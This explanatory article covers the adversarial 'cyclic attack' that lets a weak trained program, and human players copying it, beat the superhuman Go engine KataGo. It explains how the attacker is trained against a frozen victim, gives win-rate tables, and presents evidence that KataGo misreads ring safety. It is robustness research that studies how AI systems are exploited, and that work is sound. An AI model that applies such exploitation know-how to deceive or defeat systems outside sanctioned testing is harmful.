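# Why superhuman Go engines lose cyclic groups: the evidence that they misread the position

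## What must a reader know about Go and KataGo to follow the argument?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go better than the best human professionals. David Wu wrote it and first released it in 2019, and Go players now widely use it to train and to check their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program, trained solely to beat KataGo. This program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although a human novice could beat it. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a method human players have since copied. To understand why KataGo loses these rings, a reader must know when a group of stones is safe, which follows from a few simple rules.

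### Stones, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 points. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores every point that its stones occupy or surround. White receives a few extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

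When people play Go, they agree at the end which stones cannot be saved and remove them before counting. The computer rules that Wang and colleagues used determine the winner exactly, without any such agreement. A stone still on the board at the end counts for its owner unless it is stranded inside an enemy group that an algorithm proves cannot be captured.

Two points are adjacent if they are next to each other along a line, not diagonally. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a connected group, and the group's liberties are the empty points adjacent to any of its stones. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes all its stones from the board, however many there are. A group with only one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

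After placing a stone, a player first removes any enemy groups that now lack liberties, and only then checks the liberties of the new stone. A stone may therefore go on a point where it has no liberties if it takes the last liberty of an enemy group. The ko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, which stops the players from retaking the same stone forever. A fight over a point where this rule applies can decide the fate of a large group elsewhere.

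### Why a ring with one eye can die

An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two separate eyes cannot be captured. For example, thirteen black stones might fill a three-by-five rectangle except for two single points in the middle row with a stone between them. White cannot capture this group even by occupying all sixteen points around the outside. A white stone played in one eye would have no liberties, and it would capture nothing because Black would still have a liberty in the other eye.

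In the next example, ten black stones form the border of a three-by-four rectangle. The two points inside are now adjacent, and White has a stone on one of them. In the diagram, X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point.

```
.  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  .  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  .
```

This is a small cyclic group, meaning a connected group that loops round and joins itself, with enemy stones inside the loop. If the white stones outside are secure, Black loses the ring whoever plays first. Black's only liberty is the empty point inside the loop. If White plays there, White captures all ten black stones. If Black plays there, Black captures the white stone inside, but the group now has eleven stones and its only liberty is the point where the white stone stood. White then plays on that point and captures all eleven.

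The danger is harder to spot earlier on. Before White has placed any of the fourteen stones outside, the same ring has fifteen liberties, and the white stone inside looks captured. But if White controls the surrounding area so firmly that Black cannot break out, capture some of the encircling stones or make a second eye, the ring is already lost, and its many liberties only delay its capture. In a real game the ring may contain dozens of stones and cover a large part of the board.

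Go players express this with the idea of group status. A group is alive if it survives even when the opponent moves first, dead if it is captured even when its owner moves first, and undecided if the outcome depends on who moves first. A group whose only enclosed space is three empty points in a row is undecided, because its owner can make two eyes by playing in the middle and the opponent can prevent this by playing there first. Status depends on how the game would continue with best play by both sides, whereas liberties can be counted on the current board. Dead groups often stay on the board for many moves with several liberties left.

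In a capturing race, neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and neither can escape. Each player fills the other's liberties, one per turn. In the simplest case, with four liberties on each side, whoever moves first wins. With five against four, the side with five wins even if it moves second. Eyes and shared liberties complicate the count. A ring's survival can depend on a race against the stones around it or inside it, and an error of one or two liberties can turn a won race into a lost one.

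### The network: layers, channels and activations

KataGo chooses its moves using a neural network that makes forecasts about a position and a search that uses those forecasts to look ahead. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo started from random play and learned only from games against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had. The main training run produced about 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors.

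The network receives the position as a stack of board-sized maps, with a yes or no at every point. For example, one map marks the opponent's stones, and a few mark groups with one, two or three liberties. A long series of layers then processes these maps, each layer computing a new stack from the previous one. Each 19-by-19 map in a layer is a channel, and each number in a channel is an activation. The network that Wang and colleagues call Latest, the strongest available when they ran their main experiments in 2022, has 256 channels, so each layer holds 256 × 361 = 92,416 activations for one position. Its layers are grouped into 40 blocks.

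The basic operation is a convolution, which computes each new number from a small patch of the previous layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, KataGo's standard convolution is

$$c_k(x,y)=\sum_{j}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{k,j,u,v}\,\max\bigl(0,\;a_j(x+u,\,y+v)\bigr)$$

where $a_j(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $j$ at the point $(x,y)$, $c_k$ is the new channel, and the weights $w$ are numbers that training adjusts. The weights are the same everywhere on the board, so a pattern that the network has learned to detect in one corner also registers in the others. The patch is only three points by three. Information therefore travels one point further with each convolution of this kind, and activations at one side of a wide ring depend on stones at the far side only after a good many of them.

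Wu added a shortcut called global pooling to two or three blocks of each network he describes. It takes the average and the maximum of some channels over the entire board and uses them to shift the values in the remaining channels. Each of those channels receives the same shift at every point, so the rest of the network gets information about whether something is present on the board, and roughly how much of it, but not where.

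Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a channel will represent. Researchers have to find out what it responds to by experiment, for example by altering the position and seeing which activations change.

### The three heads and what they learn from

After the last block the network splits into output stages known as heads. KataGo has several, and three of them matter here.

| Head | Output | Training target |
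|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each possible next move, including a pass | How the search divided its effort among the moves when KataGo met that position in self-play |
| Value | The chance that the player to move will win | Whether that player did win the self-play game |
| Ownership | A number from −1 to 1 for every point, showing which side is likely to own it | Who owned the point when the self-play game ended |

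For the first two heads, the quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small penalty on large weights,

$$L=-1.5\,\ln v\;-\;\sum_{m} s_m\ln p_m$$

Here $v$ is the probability that the value head gave to the result that occurred, $s_m$ is the share of the search's effort that went to move $m$, and $p_m$ is the policy head's probability for that move. If the value head gives a player who goes on to lose a 50 per cent chance of winning, the first term is about 1.0. If it gives that player a 99 per cent chance, the term is about 6.9. Training therefore strongly discourages misplaced certainty, but only in positions that occur in the training games.

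KataGo's ownership head predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. It exists because a win or a loss alone gives the network little to learn from. Wu explains that the result doesn't identify which region of the board caused a defeat, whereas a map of final ownership ties the prediction error to the region where it occurred. In shorter test runs, training without the ownership and score targets took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The ownership prediction does not choose moves, but it is useful for diagnosis. If it assigns the points under a black ring to Black, the network is predicting that the ring will survive.

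All three targets come from KataGo's own games, and none of them is a group's status in the strict sense, which assumes best play. If both sides in self-play overlook the same way of killing a group, the group survives and the network learns that such groups are safe. To widen the range of positions, Wu had about 5 per cent of games branch off early into unusual openings, and in 2.5 per cent of positions KataGo tried an alternative move so that the network would learn how to answer it. These measures did not target any particular weakness.

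### Search and visits

KataGo can play the policy head's preferred move directly, but it normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search first. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it steps from move to move, at each point taking the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c)+1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after that move, from the point of view of the player to move. $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has followed it. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy head recommends and the search has rarely tried. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the search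 updates the averages along the path with the result. After a set number of rounds, KataGo plays one of the moves that the search examined most.

That number is the visit count. At one visit KataGo does not look ahead, and the policy head alone chooses the move. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest plays like a weak professional at one visit and passes the best humans beyond 128. At 512 visits they put it more than 600 points above the top-ranked player on the Elo scale, where rating differences translate into expected win rates. The estimates chain together results between different programs and assume that whatever beats a stronger player should also beat a weaker one. Their own adversary breaks that assumption, since it beats KataGo and loses to novices, so the ratings apply only to play against ordinary opponents.

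Search is only a partial check on the network, because the network supplies both $V$ and $P$. When all moves look equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to $P$, so a move with a policy probability of 0.001 gets about one visit in a thousand, even if it is the only move that saves a cyclic group. The game rules provide an outside correction if a line of play in the tree reaches the capture, because the stones then come off the simulated board and the value head evaluates a position without them. If the search stops before the capture, it has to rely on the network's estimate of whether the group will live.

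What the search maximises is also written down, which bears on what KataGo can be said to pursue. Wu's version seeks a win and, to a lesser degree, a good score. With $x$ the final margin in points, $x_0$ the margin the network predicts at the start of the search and $b$ the width of the board, the utility is

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

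with $c$ at 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 after that. The gap between a win and a loss is 2, while the second term can vary by less than 1 in total, so no margin of points makes a certain loss preferable to a certain win. Letting a large ring die is bad on both counts.

### Two ways to lose a ring

A bad move can come from misreading the position or from pursuing the wrong goal. Misperception is an error about what is true of the position, made by a system that is still trying to win. For example, a player might count six liberties for a ring that has three, conclude that the ring is safe in the capturing race, and spend the next move gaining points in a far corner. A system with a misdirected goal reads the position correctly but pursues something other than winning. For example, a program trained on games in which the side with the longest chain of stones nearly always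 won might learn to play for long chains. It would then extend a chain in the far corner even when its internal calculations correctly predicted that the ring would be captured.

The two games could have identical records. Wang and colleagues face a related problem in asking whether more search improves KataGo's judgement or only makes it less likely to form rings. They compare the second possibility to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

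The two readings also apply to different parts of KataGo. The search has an explicit aim, the utility above, and the value head supplies forecasts for it. The policy head has no written aim of its own. It learned to reproduce the search's choices in self-play, and a habit that worked there could in principle persist where it no longer helps to win. The network's activations could help show which reading fits the games where KataGo lost its rings. If they carried an accurate signal that a ring was doomed while the network's moves ignored the danger, a misdirected goal would become a serious possibility. If they represented the ring as safe throughout, KataGo would have misread the board.

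## How does the cyclic attack work, and how did human players copy it?

A small program found the cyclic attack on its own after Wang and colleagues trained it to beat KataGo by any legal means. After about a million games, its usual method was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study and a strong amateur player, then learned the method from the program's game records and used it to beat several top engines himself. The way the attack developed and the ease with which a person learned it offer some clues to the kind of mistake KataGo makes.

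### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, by playing it against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights, the victim, a method they call victim-play. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In a game it could only place stones or pass. To choose its moves, it could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it could not see the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access.

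The adversary's network, with 6 blocks and 96 channels, was far smaller than Latest's and started with random weights. A random player loses almost every game to KataGo, but the adversary could still learn from each defeat because it trained on KataGo's ownership target as well as on the game's result.

The adversary also used a different tree search. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself does. When looking ahead, the adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's own policy head. For the adversary's moves, it used much the same rule as KataGo's search, but with the adversary's own forecasts.

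Suppose KataGo's ring is in danger and its policy head gives a 95 per cent probability to a move on the far side of the board. In an ordinary search, a strong player would expect KataGo to defend the ring and would give up the attack. The adversary's search plays out this mistake in about 19 lines out of 20, so the attack looks promising.

This model of KataGo is close to exact when KataGo plays at one visit, but a victim that searches may find a threat that its policy head misses. Wang and colleagues therefore built a more accurate version that runs a full KataGo search for every simulated reply. It requires much more computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could require about 2.5 million evaluations. They trained with the original version, at 600 visits per move.

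### The curriculum and its cost

An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked this by barring KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its secure territory. The patch made little difference to KataGo's strength. At 2,048 visits, the patched Latest network won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

They then trained the adversary against increasingly strong victims in 28 stages, beginning with an early six-block KataGo network playing without search. The adversary moved on to a later network each time it won more than half its games, until it reached Latest at stage 11. From there the network stayed the same and its search increased from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games to pass each of these later stages.

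The whole training run took about 2,223 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by an Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that Latest took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used no more than about 14 per cent of the victim's training compute. It played about 1.01 million games, less than 2 per cent of the 56.6 million behind Latest. The share of games is smaller than the share of compute because games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of compute to generate. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of the victim's compute, already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits.

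These are large budgets for finding one weakness, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of KataGo's many users had exploited it before.

### How often the adversary wins

In the main tests the adversary played at 600 visits per move. Its results against the patched and unpatched versions of Latest were as follows.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Latest, patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
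| Latest | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Latest, patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Latest | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Latest | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The high win rate against the unpatched Latest shows that the adversary was not exploiting some side effect of the ban on passing.

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. To finish these games, Wang and colleagues ran many parts of the search in parallel, which makes KataGo slightly weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in sequence. The samples at the two highest settings are also small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adversary's win rate are roughly 69 to 91 per cent at one million visits and 58 to 84 per cent at ten million, so these games alone do not establish a drop between the two. The trend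 is clearer over the whole range of visits, with the adversary winning less often as KataGo searches more.

The *Cyclic attack* page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, lists ten sample games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The margins are large because the whole game depends on capturing one large group. If the capture fails, the adversary has already given away most of the board.

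### From small traps to rings

Pelrine and his colleagues sampled the adversary's games at regular intervals during training, taking five against each of four victims. Early on, before it used the cyclic attack, the adversary beat the weakest KataGo network by capturing groups whose liberties the network had misjudged, but the researchers found no consistent plan that a person could follow.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had learned to lure KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surround it with ko fights and single stones in atari. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, which let the adversary capture all of those stones on the next move. The target group was sometimes a ring but more often was not. This method worked against Latest when it played without search, but almost never when it used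 4,096 visits.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. Until nearly 500 million steps, it still struggled against victims that used search. It then began to set traps that closed earlier. Wang and colleagues measured this by counting the moves between the victim's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an older adversary against a victim with comparatively little search, and 8.4 in 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. With a longer delay, the search has to look further ahead to reach the capture.

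The training rewarded any method that beat the current victim, with no built-in preference for rings. The adversary still ended up using them, which suggests that KataGo's mistakes about rings persisted after search had corrected its simpler mistakes about liberties.

The early six-block KataGo network resisted the final attack better than Latest, although it is far weaker at Go. It made many defensive moves when it was ahead, including unnecessary ones, and some of them happened to save the group. The game records suggest that it did not detect the traps in advance. Pelrine and his colleagues compare the network to human beginners, who defend at random because they cannot tell when a defence is needed. Surviving the attack is therefore weak evidence that an engine has understood it.

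### One game in detail

Pelrine annotated a typical win by the adversary, which played White. The patched Latest played Black with 1,600 visits per move. Black plays the odd-numbered moves.

White's opening was poor. According to FAR AI's *Game analysis*, by move 9 Black estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and a human in the same position in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage.

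At move 20 White began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal judgement, but the adversary builds one like it in game after game because it needs stones for KataGo to surround. White placed most of its other stones near the edge and let Black dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps later, because an engine that is very strong in an area tends to ignore its opponent's moves there.

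At move 74 White started using the "dead" stones to help trap the black stones around them. Over more than a hundred moves it closed in on Black in the top left. By then Black's group had formed a closed loop around the white stones.

Black's last chance to save the ring came at move 189. Several simple moves would have worked, and Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. Black played elsewhere and could no longer save the ring, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

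Black could have saved the ring and still been winning by a huge margin, so losing it was not a sensible trade for something more valuable. A player who saw the danger and wanted to win would have defended it.

Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In every one it had created a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not. Some of these failures came from its low-compute model of KataGo, which predicted that KataGo would not defend, so the adversary delayed the capture and KataGo then defended. In the other six games KataGo broke out, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. Wang and colleagues point out that most of these moves were also what one would expect from a player tidying up an easily won game, so they don't necessarily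 show that KataGo had noticed the threat.

Against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary lost 9 of 50 games, and in 5 of those it had at some point held a position that was certain to win with correct play. The more computationally intensive search, which imitates KataGo's own, found the right move in all five. In three of them, simulating 100 or fewer KataGo visits was enough. Some of KataGo's wins at this level were therefore due to the adversary's errors, and the adversary's win rate of 82 per cent probably understates how often KataGo gets into serious trouble.

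### A weak player that beats KataGo

The adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice player, beat its strongest version twice. FAR AI's *Human games* gives his winning margins as 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White.

Wang and colleagues also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and received a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and the stronger dan ranks count up from there.

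The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo without search. A better model of people might have helped it a little, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some KataGo networks that it had not trained on.

The adversary's wins must come from something particular to KataGo, because these results show that the adversary had not become the stronger player.

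Odd play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random legal moves, moved along the edge of the board, filled it in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. Only mirroring ever beat the patched Latest network, and only rarely, even when the network played without search. The adversary set up rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

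### Kellin Pelrine's games

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then played it without help from a computer. He first placed a group of stones that KataGo would surround, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. Next he surrounded the ring. Finally, he made sure of the capture before KataGo defended. Throughout, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

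His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection with the authors and was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, according to FAR AI, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine also beat the same bot after giving it three, five and then nine handicap stones, which it placed on the board before he began. A professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement was complete by move 141 but had many weak points, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group.

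Pelrine also beat KataGo itself at 100,000 visits per move, far more than it needs to surpass human players. He played against a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, which FAR AI expected to be at least as strong as Latest. Pelrine had set up his inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could not save the ring and resigned.

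Completing the ring at move 95 was correct. KataGo went wrong later, by playing elsewhere when the ring needed defending.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another open-source engine that learned by playing itself. He won six of nine games at 4,096 visits and also won at 100,000 visits. FAR AI published one win against each engine at 100,000 visits but didn't say how many games he attempted. Even one win is striking, because top professionals almost never beat these engines at such settings, but the 15-game series is better evidence of how reliable the method is.

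### The press and other players

The series became news in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Pelrine, an American player one level below the top amateur rank, had beaten a top Go program without direct computer support. In that story, *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, he called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, and thought an intermediate player could use it.

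The 14 wins came against JBXKata005, which runs on KataGo, but press reports were less clear about which program had lost. On 18 February a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19 started the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) and asked whether it was KataGo. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* said it was.

Wang and colleagues report that David Wu and many others in the computer Go community soon confirmed the weakness independently. Human players used the method to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, Tencent's FineArt, and the open-source engine Sai. Wang and colleagues do not give win rates for these players, so it is unclear how often the attack succeeds.

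Human players carry out the attack somewhat differently from the adversary. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that once human players have a winning position, they usually close off every possible escape in case the engine detects the danger. Before that point, most are much less reliable than the adversary because they have had less practice at stopping a particular engine from accidentally disrupting the ring. The attack therefore takes some skill, even though the idea behind it is simple.

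### Results against engines the adversary had never met

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training (zero-shot transfer). Leela Zero played with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, both beat Latest at 128 visits in most games, which puts them above the best human players.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). It won far more often against KataGo, but a novice would not expect to win even one game against either engine. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the engine it was playing.

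Pelrine could adapt his plans to each engine, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero, although it searched only about a tenth as deeply as in its games against the adversary. His results suggest that Leela Zero's low loss rate against the adversary came more from that program's poor predictions than from a better understanding of rings.

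## What does KataGo predict while its group is being surrounded?

KataGo estimates its chance of winning each time it moves, so the records of its lost games show how it judged the position as its cyclic group was being surrounded. Wang and colleagues examined these estimates in games between their adversary and Latest. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the group. KataGo's last chance to save the group usually comes several moves earlier, so the drop comes too late to help.

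### Confidence over a whole game

Wang and colleagues compared the forecasts across many games by scoring each one with binary cross-entropy, the value term of KataGo's training loss without its weight of 1.5. A forecast of a 99 per cent chance of winning scores 0.01 if the player wins and 4.6 if it loses.

In the games that Latest lost to the adversary while playing at 4,096 visits, the average of these scores stayed high for most of the game. It came close to the level of ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

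The 40 or 50 moves are counted back from the end of the game, so the drop does not mean that KataGo noticed the danger that many moves before the capture. Play often continues long after the ring is captured. In one game that Wang and colleagues selected at random, the adversary captured the ring at move 273 and the game ended at move 347. The average may therefore fall mainly because most of the games already contain a capture by that stage.

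The high scores early in the game are also ambiguous. KataGo usually had a winning position at that point, and a player who knew how to defend the ring would have won. In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo could still have won by a huge margin until move 189. A 99 per cent forecast was then a fair description of the position, although it was a poor prediction of how KataGo would play from there.

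The strongest evidence that KataGo misreads the position comes from its forecasts once the position is lost against correct play. It often still predicted a near-certain win until the capture was one move away. Its value head learned from self-play, so it may partly have been predicting the result against an opponent that would also miss the capture. Even so, the forecast was badly wrong about the actual position.

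### Swings during a ko fight

The collapse isn't always a single drop. In the randomly selected game, KataGo played White at 4,096 visits, and the fate of its ring became tied up with a ko fight. FAR AI published KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning at several of its turns:

| Move | 248 | 250 | 254 | 266 | 268 | 272 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's estimate | 91% | below 1% | above 99% | below 1% | 99% | below 1% |

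The adversary captured the ring on the next move, and KataGo's estimate stayed below 1 per cent for the rest of the game.

Before retaking the stone in a ko fight, a player has to make a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer. If a ring's survival depends on the ko, an engine that doesn't read the fight to the end may change its prediction every time a player captures the ko stone.

With best play by both sides, however, every position in these games is either won or lost, since the komi of 6.5 points rules out a draw. A winning position becomes a losing one only if the player who is ahead makes a mistake. For all six estimates to be right, KataGo and the adversary would have had to take turns making five such mistakes in 24 moves. That can happen in a complicated ko, but it's more likely that some of the estimates were wrong.

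### The adversary's forecasts

The adversary's own predictions were less confident than KataGo's during these games and changed much more slowly. Its training data explains this better than network size, since its network is far smaller than KataGo's. The adversary's value head learned from games against KataGo in which one side regularly captured a large group that the other had left undefended. Moderate confidence is reasonable when the result depends on whether KataGo defends in time.

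Wang and colleagues published more detailed figures for their earlier adversary, which won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. In 250 games against Latest without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

On the adversary's second-to-last move, KataGo's predicted score had a mean squared error of 49,742, or a typical error of about 223 points. The adversary's mean squared error was 3.18, or a typical error of less than 2 points. The adversary predicted that it would win 98.6 per cent of the games, and it won 98.8 per cent. That attack did not involve rings, but these results show that a small network can forecast such games accurately once it has trained on enough of them.

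### Testing KataGo on its last chance to win

KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more. Search may correct its judgement of rings, but Wang and colleagues list other possible reasons. The adversary's model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. An older adversary did better when it simulated KataGo's full search instead, and won every game it played that way. When KataGo searches far more than the victims used in training, it may also play in ways that are new to the adversary. It may also build fewer rings when it searches more.

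To avoid some of these problems, the researchers tested KataGo on fixed positions. An expert player on the team studied games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. Its opponent in these games was an older version of the adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

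The expert chose ten positions in which the good and bad moves were fairly clear. In many other positions, a player can put off the decision with a threat that the opponent has to answer, so a single move doesn't show whether the player understood the danger. Wang and colleagues then let KataGo search each of the ten positions with more and more visits and recorded which move it ranked first.

They ran the same test on six more positions from games with especially short traps, in which there were only three moves between KataGo's last chance to save its group and the capture.

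| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Ten positions: inconclusive | Ten positions: losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

KataGo erred in all ten positions at 1,600 visits because the expert took them from games it had lost at that setting, choosing the point of the decisive mistake in each. The amount of search it needed to correct these mistakes is more informative. At 500,000 visits, about 300 times as many, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. In one of the six short traps, it still chose wrongly at one million visits and found the right move only at 2.5 million.

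The improvement was not perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000. The test also ignored some randomness in KataGo's search. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 16 positions, selected by hand. Still, KataGo eventually solved or improved its play in every position except one of the ten, where it still preferred a losing move at 500,000 visits.

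The ring was already on the board in these positions, and the adversary's ability to predict KataGo played no part. It is therefore hard to attribute all the gains from search to KataGo building fewer rings.

### Why search helps when it reaches the capture

The search averages the network's estimates over the positions it examines after each move, and uses the real result only where a simulated game finishes. Most searches in the middle of a game don't reach the end, but they can still reach the capture of the ring. After that capture, the network's estimate no longer depends on whether the ring is safe, and the position is easy to assess because KataGo is missing such a large group.

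The search has to find many positions in which the ring has been captured before they change its choice of move. Suppose it has examined 1,000 positions after a move in a far corner that leaves the ring to die, and the network has put KataGo's chance of winning at 99 per cent in all of them. If the search then finds ten positions in which the adversary has captured the ring, each with an estimate of 1 per cent, the average falls only to about 98 per cent. It would take another 990 such positions to bring it down to 50 per cent.

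Once the search finds the capture, it explores that line more often because the capture is a strong reply for the adversary, so the average eventually falls. But if the network treats the ring as safe, it is likely to give the adversary's attacking moves a low probability, and the search will be slow to try them. The search may then have to repeat this process for every other attractive move that ignores the ring. It can prefer a move that saves the ring only after it has found the flaws in those alternatives.

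This also fits the way KataGo's confidence collapses. Even a small search is likely to find the capture when the adversary can take the ring on its next move, but when the capture is several moves away, KataGo depends more on the network's evaluation.

### Traps that close earlier

An adversary can therefore protect its attack by making KataGo's decisive mistake happen earlier. Wang and colleagues measured the number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture, which they call moves-to-capture. The average rose from 6.36 in the older adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits to 8.36 in the final adversary's wins at ten million (p = 0.0143). They assumed that the adversary captured as quickly as possible. They included any delaying moves KataGo actually played, but not every one it could have played, since many would have made no difference to the search. They also replaced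 one sampled game that contained an unusually complicated triple ko. With 25 games in each set and standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 0.4 to 3.6 moves, so its size is quite uncertain.

Six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits had a gap of three moves, and these supplied the six short traps in the test. Every game against KataGo at ten million visits had a gap of at least five moves.

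The comparison changes two things at once, because the adversary had trained for longer and its opponent searched more. Wang and colleagues think the adversary learned to favour deeper traps during its extra training against stronger victims. They also note that KataGo probably wins more often when a trap is easier to see, and the sample leaves out the games KataGo won. They don't think this omission explains much of the difference, since the adversary still won about three-quarters of its games at that setting.

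How strongly the network steers the search away from the right line seems to matter as well as the number of moves before the capture. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post by the researchers about later attacks on KataGo, one reader suggested that the attacks might work by pushing the disaster too far ahead for the search to reach. KataGo's developer replied that this wasn't true of the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the ko rule then stops it from recapturing. He described it as a blind spot in the policy and value heads only two or three moves deep, which he said made it easier for search to fix than the mistakes about rings. But the six short ring traps were also only three moves deep, and KataGo solved none of them at 5,000 visits.

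### One billion visits

Wang and colleagues then took five random games in which the final adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits. They found KataGo's last chance to win in each game and had it search that position with one billion visits, which they estimate is about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other. KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

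A search of this size can miss a capture that is eight moves away. If each player has 14 plausible moves at every turn, there are roughly 1.5 billion possible sequences of that length. KataGo searches only some of them, and it can go much deeper along the lines its network rates as promising. But if the network rates the wrong lines highly, most of the extra visits go to those.

The test shows that some mistakes about rings can persist in a search thousands of times larger than the one that solved most of the older adversary's positions. The five positions are an especially hard sample because KataGo had already gone wrong in them with a million visits, so the test does not measure how often KataGo would lose with a billion visits for the whole game. With that much search throughout, it might defend earlier or never enter such a position.

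Search also helps more against some attacks than others. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries to beat KataGo networks that had undergone adversarial training, which is further training on positions or games in which the attack is under way. One ring attack still won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another won 42 per cent, at the same number of visits, against a network that the researchers had trained to resist such attacks.

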